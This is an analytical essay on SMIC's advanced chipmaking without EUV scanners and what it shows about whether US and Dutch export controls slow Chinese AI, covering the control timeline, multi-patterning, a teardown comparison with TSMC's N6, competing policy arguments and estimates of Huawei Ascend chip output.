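# SMIC as evidence on whether chip export controls slow Chinese AI

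## What SMIC makes without EUV, and what the controls forbid

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker and the main manufacturer of the country's home-designed AI chips. For more than six years, the United States and the Netherlands have kept it from buying the machines that print the finest circuits. SMIC has still moved to finer processes by using older machines. Some people take its chips as proof that export controls have failed. Others answer that the chips are few, expensive and behind the frontier, roughly as one would expect if the controls are constraining SMIC.

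SMIC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips that other companies design. Its key customer for advanced chips is Huawei, the Chinese electronics group, whose HiSilicon arm designs the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones and its Ascend AI chips. A foundry builds many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cuts the wafer into dies, each of which is one chip. The share of dies that work well enough to sell is called the yield. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its dies work, so a low yield raises the cost of each good chip. Most AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

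A node is a generation of manufacturing process. The number in a name like "7 nm" is a label for transistor density, not a measured length. The density a foundry can achieve depends above all on lithography, in which a scanner shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The best DUV machines are immersion scanners, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners, and China cannot buy them.

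### The controls

These are the measures that matter for SMIC, in order:

- 2019 to early 2020: SMIC had reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, according to Silicon UK's *US 'Pressured' Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*, and the Dutch government at first licensed the sale. US officials lobbied against it and showed the Dutch prime minister a classified intelligence report, as Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* disclosed. By early 2020 the two governments had an informal agreement to withhold the licence.
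- May and August 2020: The United States barred foundries that use its technology from making chips for Huawei without a licence. Huawei lost its main supplier, Taiwan's TSMC, and turned to SMIC.
- 18 December 2020: The US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, a register of companies that exporters may supply with US goods only under licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) set a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below, EUV included, and case-by-case review for the rest. Few tools are unique to those nodes, so the wording let a great deal through.
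- 7 October 2022: Washington required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China and for items bound for Chinese factories that make advanced logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below. Chinese-owned factories face a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) also restricted the help that US persons may give such factories.
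- October 2023 to January 2024: New US rules covered more products and countries, as the title of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* indicates. Dutch controls on some DUV machines took effect in January. By April, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024), Washington was pressing the Dutch to end servicing of machines already in China.
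- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the limits on chipmaking tools again and brought HBM under control.
- January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks on the customers for whom foundries and chip packagers make advanced chips.
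- 16 November 2026: The bureau filed a rule on remote access to AI chips and on overseas foundries. It took effect on 19 November.

The last of these, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), targets computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Anyone who ships advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will supply a significant volume of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 points of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia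 H100, a common yardstick for AI chips, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Recommender systems like those that shops and social media use are exempt.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. When a foundry or packager exports an advanced logic chip, US officials presume that it is a data-centre AI chip and needs a licence. An April amendment from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) listed three ways to overcome that presumption, using approved designers, approved packagers or authorised designers. The rule leaves fewer of these options to designers in places that face a licence requirement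 for AI chips, which makes it harder for them to use foreign foundries. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

The rule closes two alternatives to SMIC, renting American chips overseas and having a foreign foundry make a Chinese design, but it doesn't affect SMIC's own equipment. If the rule holds, China will have to meet more of its demand for AI computing with whatever SMIC can produce.

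DUV machines are the large remaining gap in the controls. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). A bill called the MATCH Act would close the gap by banning all sales of immersion scanners to China, and the Senate version would also end their servicing. As of late November, it was attached to the Senate's defence bill (@lithos_graphein 2026, *Lithography War*). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of its own machines.

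### How coarse light prints fine lines

The pitch of a pattern is the distance from one line to the next. A single exposure cannot print a pitch smaller than 2 × k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens accepts, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25. For an immersion DUV scanner, with λ at 193 nm and NA at 1.35, the minimum pitch is about 72 nm, and in practice factories stay closer to 80 nm. The tightest wires in SMIC's newest process have a pitch of 32.5 nm, so an immersion scanner cannot print them in a single exposure.

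Multi-patterning bridges the difference. In the version that SMIC appears to use for its finest layers, engineers:

1. print a row of temporary ridges at a pitch the scanner can manage;
2. coat the ridges and the gaps between them with a thin, even film;
3. etch straight down, so that the film survives only on the sides of the ridges;
4. remove the ridges, which leaves two thin walls where each one stood, at half the original pitch;
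5. use the walls as a stencil to etch the layer below.

That process is called double patterning. In quadruple patterning, engineers repeat the film, etch and removal steps, using the walls as the new ridges. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) worked out an example from a Huawei phone chip they took apart for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The chip's fins, the upright slivers of silicon that carry current through each transistor, most likely began as a printed pattern with a pitch of 128 nm, which was halved to 64 nm and then to 32 nm.

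Each round adds deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection, any of which can spoil the wafer. The method also produces only long parallel lines, so the factory needs more masks to cut them to length. Each extra mask must align with the existing pattern to within a few nanometres. Misalignment, called overlay error, can cause a cut to sever a wire or leave two joined. The extra exposures also take up scanner time, so the same machines produce fewer wafers. The film's thickness helps determine where the final lines fall, so small deviations in thickness make the spacing uneven. Ahmad and Wagner measured line widths alternating between 21.5 and 24 nm in the tightest wiring layer. EUV can print many such layers in one exposure.

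### From a mining chip to the Kirin 9030

TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. SMIC followed, selling its own 7 nm-class chips by July 2022 and possibly a year earlier. Those first chips, made on a process SMIC calls N+1, were for bitcoin mining. Mining chips are easier to make than phone processors because they lack the dense on-chip memory that phone processors need.

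A harder chip to make followed on 29 August 2023, when Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone with the Kirin 9000S, a processor that SMIC made on its N+2 process. The launch came almost eleven months after the October 2022 rules, but it is weaker evidence about those rules than the dates suggest, because SMIC had been working on N+2 since early 2020 or before. SMIC also used foreign equipment to make the chip. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than a tenth of the types of advanced machine that a 7 nm factory needs.

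N+2 was a step down for Huawei. Its last flagship phone chip before the cut-off was made on N5, TSMC's 5 nm-class process, and had three AI cores. The N+2 chips had two, probably to save area. Huawei used N+2 for two more processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, before moving to N+3 with the Kirin 9030 in late 2025. Lee (2026), in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, reports that the Pro version was then the most advanced chip made in China.

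Sources disagree on whether N+3 counts as a 7 nm or a 5 nm process. Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, said in an interview covered by *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026) that Chinese logic chips now perform at levels equivalent to 7 nm and 5 nm. N+3 belongs in the 7 nm class by density. It has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, and Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC would need about 138 million to match N5, TSMC's 5 nm process.

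### N+3 beside TSMC's N6

Ahmad and Wagner's teardown compares the Kirin 9030 with the MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on its N6 process. N6 and the SMIC process used for the Kirin both grew out of earlier 7 nm-class processes. Because only TSMC could buy any machine on the market, the comparison comes close to a controlled test of how denying tools to a foundry affects it. The density figures weight the area of a simple logic gate at 60 percent and that of a larger storage circuit at 40 percent.

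| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |
| Distance between transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Patterning of that layer | quadruple | double |

SMIC's N+3 process is 5 percent denser than TSMC's N6. The gates are equally far apart, so the entire difference comes from N+3's shorter standard cell, the basic block designers use to build circuits. SMIC shortened the cell partly by placing electrical contacts directly over the working part of the transistor, which N6 does not do. As a result, N+3's wiring needs quadruple patterning, while N6's needs only double. N+3's 32.5 nm wire pitch is also tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's newest laptop processors, but Ahmad and Wagner call that comparison cherry-picked. Intel delivers power from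 the back of the chip, so it does not need such tight wires on the front.

The comparison is imperfect because the Helio is a cheap chip of about 29 mm² and the Kirin is a flagship of about 140 mm², and because the measurements come from a handful of cross-sections. Cross-sections can distinguish double from quadruple patterning, but they can't show which of TSMC's layers used EUV, the yield, or the price of a wafer. The extra patterning strongly suggests that N+3 costs more and is less mature than N6, but it doesn't show how much more it costs.

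The Kirin compares worst on power consumption. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt against 4.5, or about 5.4 times as much work per watt. SMIC's manufacturing accounts for only part of this gap. Apple uses TSMC processes several generations newer than N6, and Huawei's core design is also dated, performing about as well per clock cycle as one that Arm, the British chip designer, released in 2021. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap to both process and design but do not estimate how much each contributes.

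Their figures for an older Apple chip, the M1 of 2020, allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from design and how much from the process. TSMC made the M1 on N5, which is much closer to N+3 than Apple's current process is. The M1's main core is 57 percent faster than Huawei's when both use about 4.5 watts. It does 35 percent more work per clock cycle, mostly because of its design. The remaining factor of about 1.16 comes from a higher clock speed at the same power, which depends more on the process. By this estimate, design explains about two thirds of the gap. That understates the process's share, because a denser process gives designers more transistors for wider cores and bigger caches. Even so, the fivefold figure can't be used to estimate how much performance an Ascend chip loses to SMIC's process.

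### Three tests of whether the controls work

People who argue over whether the controls "work" often have different tests in mind.

One measure of the controls is the most advanced process that SMIC can reach. According to CSIS, the October 2022 rules aimed to push Chinese chipmaking back to a level before 14 nm by cutting off spare parts, maintenance and software updates as well as new machines. The controls failed to do this. SMIC was already selling 7 nm-class chips when the rules came out, and it has introduced two better processes since. The controls look more effective when judged by how far SMIC trails the leaders, since its best process in late 2025 matched a TSMC process that was several generations old.

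Another test is how many AI chips China can make. A phone processor shows that a process exists, but not that SMIC can run it at the volume needed for AI. AI dies are several times larger than the Kirin die, so fewer fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect. Total output depends on SMIC's monthly wafer capacity, its yield and the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The pace of Chinese AI is the test closest to the controls' official purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) stated the aim of limiting China's ability to obtain advanced chips or "further develop AI" for uses contrary to US interests. This test is also the hardest to apply, because SMIC is only one source of compute for Chinese labs. They have also bought foreign chips and rented others abroad, and better algorithms let them do more with the chips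 they have. Chinese labs could therefore keep up for years even if SMIC fell short. SMIC could also reach a 5 nm-class process but supply too few chips to affect the pace of Chinese AI.

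## Two readings of SMIC's progress

People who say the controls failed can mean two things, which lead to opposite policies. Some mean that the controls leaked, because SMIC reached 7 nm with machines it should not have been able to buy, and that governments should therefore tighten the rules. Others mean that the controls backfire by giving Chinese firms a captive market and a reason to replace foreign tools, so tightening makes matters worse. The rival reading is that the controls constrain SMIC, which would be much stronger without them. This is compatible with thinking the rules leaked, and Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who wrote CSIS's 2023 paper on the Mate 60 Pro, has argued for both.

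### The case that the controls leaked

Two weeks after Huawei launched the phone, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) argued in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, published by SemiAnalysis, that the controls were clearly failing. They said SMIC could still get nearly every tool that TSMC and Intel had used for their own 7 nm-class processes. TSMC had used an ASML immersion scanner, the NXT:1980i, to bring its first 7 nm process to more than 100,000 wafers a month, and ASML could still sell and service that series in China. Most of the other machines, used for deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection, work in both 28 nm and 7 nm factories. Patel and colleagues alleged that SMIC was ordering such tools ostensibly for 28 nm production but using them for 7 nm.

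US licensing made this easy. The "uniquely required" test in the Entity List rule of December 2020 covered little besides EUV. Industry sources told Allen that chipmakers sometimes use more than 90 percent of the same equipment for nodes at 10 nm and below as for older nodes. A supplier only had to point out this overlap in its application, and officials, who are trained to follow the letter of a rule, frequently approved it. Some tools that US firms had built in Singapore or Malaysia did not count as American and needed no licence.

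Officials approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for shipments to SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, according to a Reuters count cited by CSIS. That is the most suppliers could ship under those licences, and SMIC can't have spent anything close to it. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) puts SMIC's record quarterly revenue at $3.19 billion, so $42 billion would be more than three years of sales even at that pace. Still, the approvals show that the rule stopped little. After August 2021 officials denied nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced factories, but by then SMIC may already have been selling 7 nm chips.

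The October 2022 rules replaced the "uniquely required" test with one based on how a tool would be used. An exporter could no longer ship a tool if it knew the tool would go to an advanced production line, or if it knew the factory made chips but not at which node. In practice, this stopped American suppliers from shipping tools to SN1 and SN2, SMIC's two most advanced factories in Shanghai. For SMIC's other sites, suppliers relied on a signed statement from the customer and whatever else they could find out. Industry sources told Allen that SMIC also bought through shell companies.

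Japan and the Netherlands had not yet brought in matching controls. China imported $2.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2022 and $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from those two countries. Japan's controls began only in late July 2023, and until January 2024 Dutch firms could complete deliveries they already had licences for.

It is unclear how much of SMIC's buying was illegal. One of Allen's sources called the diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant", while others said the rumours that whole machines were being diverted were entirely false, and nobody produced proof. The argument that the controls leaked doesn't depend on the answer, since SMIC could legally buy most of what it needed.

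Patel told Zhang and Schneider (2023), in *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, that the rules were like taking one piece out of a jigsaw puzzle. China can make one missing piece, at some expense, but could not make a hundred missing pieces of a 200-piece puzzle. Patel and colleagues therefore wanted to limit many things at once, including immersion scanners, the servicing of existing machines, photoresist, masks, etching and deposition. With these limits, they wrote, the allies "could stop the Chinese semiconductor industry in its tracks". The Senate version of the MATCH Act would enact the first two.

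They also made a forecast that we can now check. If the restrictions stayed as they were, they expected Huawei and SMIC to produce a true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026, and thought immersion scanners could make chips with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. Doing without EUV would raise the cost of lithography by 55 to 60 percent. Since lithography is about 30 percent of the cost of a 5 nm process, the whole process would cost only around 20 percent more before any loss of yield, an increase that China could easily subsidise.

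N+3 arrived on schedule in late 2025, but in its own teardown, which Ahmad co-wrote, SemiAnalysis put the density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, at least 13 percent below what it had thought possible. The shortfall doesn't prove the 2023 analysis wrong, because the US and Dutch governments tightened the restrictions several times in between. But it fits poorly with the unqualified statement in 2023 that the controls were not limiting China's manufacturing capabilities.

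Allen drew a more careful conclusion from the same phone than Chinese state media, which had declared that it showed "how ineffective Washington's tech sanctions have been". Allen saw SMIC's progress as good evidence that the controls had missed some of their aims, including keeping SMIC from going below 10 nm, but not as enough to settle whether they were strategically useless. Controls that fail to stop a company can still limit its size, delay it and raise its costs. Allen also pointed to the memory maker YMTC, which had to drop plans for its most advanced product, at least for a time, after Washington imposed a nearly total ban on it in December 2022.

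### The case that they backfire

Chip factories have good reason to avoid unproven tools, since one bad machine can spoil wafers that have already been through hundreds of steps. Before the controls, Chinese factories therefore bought foreign equipment when they could, and Chinese toolmakers seldom got the production experience they needed to improve. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay in the US policy journal American Affairs, argues that the controls broke this cycle and gave Chinese toolmakers "rocket fuel". It forecasts that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will probably be able to operate with half its tools made at home, which nobody would have expected in 2022. CXMT, a memory maker that has had no access to American tools since January 2025, has become a testing ground for domestic ones. Memory is somewhat easier to make than logic, and the essay expects toolmakers to apply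 what they learn from memory to logic.

The same essay acknowledges that SMIC still depends on ASML's DUV scanners and, under pressure from Huawei, pushes them beyond their intended capabilities, often with "low and inconsistent yields". The writer thinks freedom from US technology is still quite distant. So the backfire argument is mostly a claim about the late 2020s, and the chips SMIC has made so far on foreign machines are little evidence for it.

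CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* makes a similar case and reaches a very different conclusion from Allen's. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell accept that the controls briefly set China back but call them "at best a short-term palliative". Beijing used to put most of its money into factories and assumed that Western technology would stay available. Now it is also putting huge sums into chip research. Products that are nearly as good as Western ones can win sales in China and so pay for the next round of development. They recommend public investment in the American industry. Some of their examples are weak. They cite a laboratory transistor from Peking University and a carbon-nanotube chip, but a laboratory device is far from a process that yields thousands of wafers a month. They also grant that controls may be effective on chipmaking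 machines, which are heavy and hard to install and maintain, whereas chips are easy to smuggle.

Other critics focus more on the cost to American firms. ITIF, a Washington think tank, supports keeping advanced AI technology from China's military, but its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) calls cutting US companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) treats the Mate 60 Pro as a rational market response to a misguided policy, but concedes that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

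Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes the argument about chips themselves. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) describes his prepared remarks for two House committees on 1 December 2026, in which he warned that restricting US suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to build scale, technology and standards. He compared this to 5G, where he thinks America made the same mistake. His written statement for the Senate two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), was more general. It said that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that America should get the most advanced chips first, but it did not mention Huawei.

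Nvidia has money at stake. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) recalls Huang's complaint that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI developer Anthropic, opposes selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, but he has an interest too, because his company competes with Chinese labs. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, accuses frontier labs in general of backing the controls to protect themselves from competition.

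Chinese commentators tend to treat the matter as settled. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing industry institute, told the state-run Global Times that China would replace foreign chips whether Washington tightened its controls or eased them. This is hard to reconcile with the backfire argument, because if substitution will happen either way, the controls do not cause it and easing them would not slow it. But in another Global Times article, *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), Chinese experts warn that tougher rules risk speeding up domestic alternatives. Analysts consulted for Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) said that tighter controls could partly constrain China's access to advanced computing power, and that demand in China for affordable AI services could speed up the shift to domestic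 chips.

Xiang was commenting on SMIC's record third quarter of 2026, when its net profit more than doubled from a year earlier. China brought in 90.8 percent of revenue, so SMIC has a strong home market. The results are weaker evidence about advanced chips, because SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited AI-related demand for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. These are supporting parts, not the processors that the controls target.

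### The case that the controls bind

In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) challenged the backfire argument with examples from two industries that Washington did not restrict. The United States put no export controls on equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the equipment. In electric cars, Tesla's Shanghai factory came to buy more than 95 percent of its parts locally, and the suppliers it helped train now also serve its Chinese rivals. Selling to China did not make Chinese companies content to stay customers. Chip toolmakers provided some similar training before October 2022. They helped Chinese factories install equipment and solve production problems, and sometimes did contract research on advanced processes.

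Allen accepts part of what the critics say. When Washington cut off the telecoms firm ZTE in April 2018, the shock persuaded Chinese leaders that they could not rely on American technology. In 2019, when no significant controls applied to YMTC, the company assigned more than 800 people from its own staff and its suppliers' to a project to remove American equipment from its supply chain. The controls clearly increased China's motivation to build its own tools, but Allen argues that motivation is only one of the things it needs to build them.

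The solar and car examples show that China can take over an industry without any push from export controls, but that push may still have mattered in chips. The American Affairs essayist thinks chips are the exception, because factories at the frontier had such strong reasons to avoid domestic tools. Market shares are a better test. Doug Fuller of Copenhagen Business School, whom CSIS cites, estimated that Chinese toolmakers raised their share of the home market from 8.5 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022. Nearly all of that growth came before the October 2022 rules, but it followed the US action against ZTE and Huawei's loss of access to TSMC, and most of it followed SMIC's addition to the Entity List. The timing fits the idea that the threat of being cut off drove factories to domestic suppliers.

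But most of those sales were for old nodes, and the amounts were small. China's ten largest toolmakers took in $2.2 billion in the first half of 2023, less than half of what the country spent on imported equipment in two months of that summer. The backfire effect looks real, but until 2023 it had done little to help SMIC make 7 nm chips.

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) distinguishes the effects of the tool controls from those of the chip controls. Restrictions on tools had left China producing so few AI chips that Huawei got more from TSMC, through a shell company, than from Chinese factories. Restrictions on finished AI chips had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models. The article also contains an answer to Huang's worry about American market share. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips because SMIC could not make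 Ascend chips in quantity. On this view, the tool controls protect Nvidia's sales in China.

### SMIC without the controls

The order of events rules out some of the stronger claims on both sides. China set up its main state chip fund in 2014 and published the Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. SMIC announced its SN1 and SN2 fabs in 2017, the year before the US sanctioned ZTE, and was already selling 7 nm chips when the October 2022 rules came out. Those rules therefore can't have prompted SMIC to make 7 nm chips, and the existence of the chips can't show that the rules were useless. The earlier measures are the ones to examine. The Dutch refusal to license EUV exports kept SMIC from getting EUV machines, while the ban on foundries serving Huawei led Huawei to turn to SMIC.

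Allen thinks it possible that with EUV machines and other advanced tools, Chinese chipmakers would now be at or near parity with the world leaders. The AI Frontiers article makes a bolder guess, that SMIC would probably have outgrown Samsung and Intel as a maker of advanced AI chips and been second only to TSMC. That guess assumes that one EUV scanner would have led to many more and that Beijing would have paid for them. Both assumptions are reasonable, since ASML was ready to ship and SMIC planned to develop an EUV process with European laboratories such as IMEC.

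But SMIC was well behind before anyone restricted what it could buy. In late 2019 SN1 was making 3,000 wafers a month at 14 nm, when TSMC had been mass-producing 7 nm chips for at least a year. Doug O'Laughlin, a chip analyst, pointed out to Zhang and Schneider that Intel could buy any machine it liked and still struggled for years with its 7 nm-class process. EUV would have spared SMIC much of the multi-patterning in N+3 and let it make more working chips with the same effort. It is unclear whether EUV would have put SMIC in second place.

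The guess also leaves out the customers. In August 2018 Huawei announced a 7 nm phone processor within weeks of Apple's, and in 2019 it released a 7 nm AI chip, the first Ascend 910, before Nvidia had one. TSMC made both Huawei chips. Beijing was then ordering government agencies to remove foreign technology within three years, and Huawei was ready to supply the replacements. If Washington had not stepped in, Huawei would have had strong reason to stay with TSMC, and SMIC would have lacked a customer whose early orders help a foundry master each new process. Patel and colleagues compare Huawei's role at SMIC to Apple's at TSMC.

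Chinese designers' choices since then support this. Xiaomi, which can still use TSMC, has its phone processors made there at 3 nm. Biren, Moore Threads and other AI chip designers turned to SMIC after the Entity List shut them out of TSMC. Huawei used a shell company to regain access to TSMC. The backfire argument is right that the controls on Huawei and other Chinese designers gave SMIC advanced business it would otherwise have struggled to win.

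Nvidia's absence works in the same direction. China legally imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024, and with unrestricted sales Ascend would have had a harder time finding buyers outside the state sector. Reopening the market now might not undo this effect. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best, around the start of 2026. EconoTimes reports that in the quarter that ended in July, shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and that Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling all the chips it had licences for. Nvidia has since announced that it is no longer shipping the H200 to China. Huang may be right that the controls helped to create a protected market for Huawei, but Beijing's own restrictions now help protect it too.

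So the controls have brought SMIC customers while keeping machines from it. Extra customers help most when a factory has idle capacity, but SMIC is running close to full, and Zhao says the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that will last until at least mid-2028. More demand therefore raises SMIC's prices and profits and helps pay for new factories, but it adds few AI chips until SMIC can equip those factories and run them at a decent yield.

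## How many AI chips China can make, and what limits the number

SMIC does not publish its yield on AI chips or the number of advanced wafers it makes, so every estimate of China's output relies on anonymous sources or outside models. Published estimates of each number differ by a factor of about two.

### Yield and wafer capacity

In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, put SMIC's yield on AI chips at about 40 percent. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that industry sources disputed this and said the yield was still about 20 percent. About 80 of the dies used in Huawei's Ascend 910B fit on a wafer, so at that yield SMIC was getting about 16 fully working dies from each one. The report suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that run at reduced performance, for which Huawei had little demand.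 By comparison, when Nvidia moved its processors to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, about 41.5 percent came out free of defects.

The evidence for 2026 is vaguer. A person in the AI chip supply chain told the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报 (*海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？*, 2026) that yields are close to ideal on small dies but will take time to improve on large AI dies. The same person said that companies usually sell chips that miss the top specification as lower-grade versions. If so, companies now sell more dies than fully work, and a yield figure means little unless its source specifies whether it counts all sellable dies or only fully working ones.

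Allen's sources said in early 2025 that SMIC was making 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and aimed for 50,000 by the end of the year. A shortage of American machines for etching, deposition and inspection limited its output. SMIC had stockpiled enough ASML lithography scanners for 85,000 wafers a month across its SN1 and SN2 fabs. In late 2024 and early 2025, it reportedly got many of the American machines it lacked from other Chinese sites, including those of two companies, SiEn and Pensun, that had bought them legally after telling American suppliers they would make only older kinds of chip.

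*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these numbers conservative. But in February 2026, Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reported, citing sources, that China as a whole was making fewer than 20,000 a month and wanted to reach 100,000 within one or two years. Part of the gap may come from comparing capacity with output, because a new machine adds no output until engineers have installed and tuned it. Nikkei Asia's figure is later and describes actual production, so it deserves more weight for early 2026.

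### From wafers to chips

If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month only for the 910B die, with 80 dies a wafer and a 20 percent yield, it would get 320,000 good dies a month, or 3.84 million a year. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, combines two of these dies, so a year's output would be enough for 1.92 million chips. A 40 percent yield would double the number. Packaging, the step that joins the dies to their memory, then ruins about a quarter of the 910Cs, according to Allen's sources. The table shows how many would be left each year.

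| | 20 percent yield | 40 percent yield |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 wafers a month | 1.44 million | 2.88 million |
| 45,000 wafers a month | 3.24 million | 6.48 million |

These are upper limits, since SMIC also has to make phone processors and chips for other customers. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that only a fairly small share of SMIC's wafers went to Ascend, because smaller phone chips were better business. Nikkei Asia's sources said that central and local governments help decide which designers get capacity, with Huawei first, followed by Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head.

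Phone chips are better business because they are smaller. A simple formula for yield is e^(−A × D), where A is die area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. It assumes that defects fall at random and that any defect ruins a die. A 20 percent yield at 665 mm², the size of the 910B die, implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. The next table applies that density to the smaller dies of the Ascend 950 (Huawei's main AI chip for 2026) and the Kirin 9030 (a phone processor). A standard geometric approximation gives the number of dies per wafer.

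| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 665 mm² | 80 | 20 percent | 16 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 143 | 38 percent | 54 |
| Kirin 9030 | about 140 mm² | 448 | 71 percent | 319 |

This calculation is only illustrative, because SMIC makes the newer chips on a different process, real defects tend to cluster, and designers include spare circuits that can make a flawed die usable. The result for the phone chip is still close to the 50 to 70 percent yield that CSIS reports for SMIC's phone processors. A 40 percent yield on the 910B would imply about 82 percent for the phone chip, which fits CSIS's range less well.

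With these numbers, a wafer that yields 319 working phone processors would provide enough working dies for only eight 910Cs. SMIC could therefore make plenty of phone processors at a defect rate that would leave data centres short of AI chips.

The effect of die size on yield also helps explain why the Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm², while the 910C has two of 665 mm². Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield. The 950's rated performance is lower, at about half that of an H100, compared with roughly 0.8 times for the 910C. But a wafer would yield 27 pairs of the smaller dies, and so about twice as much computing capacity as a wafer of 910C dies.

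In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire says the drop in performance may be a sign that SMIC was struggling to make the larger chip. McGuire also raises the possibility that TSMC had made nearly all the earlier Ascend dies.

### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei got 910B dies from TSMC through Sophgo, a shell company. Government officials told Allen that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies, and Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million.

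The stock of TSMC dies could have supplied every Ascend chip Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Together these chips contain about 2 million dies, and making them required about 2.6 million after allowing for packaging losses. SMIC did make Ascend dies in those years, but the growth in Huawei's shipments doesn't show how many. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies inside, along with memory from South Korea.

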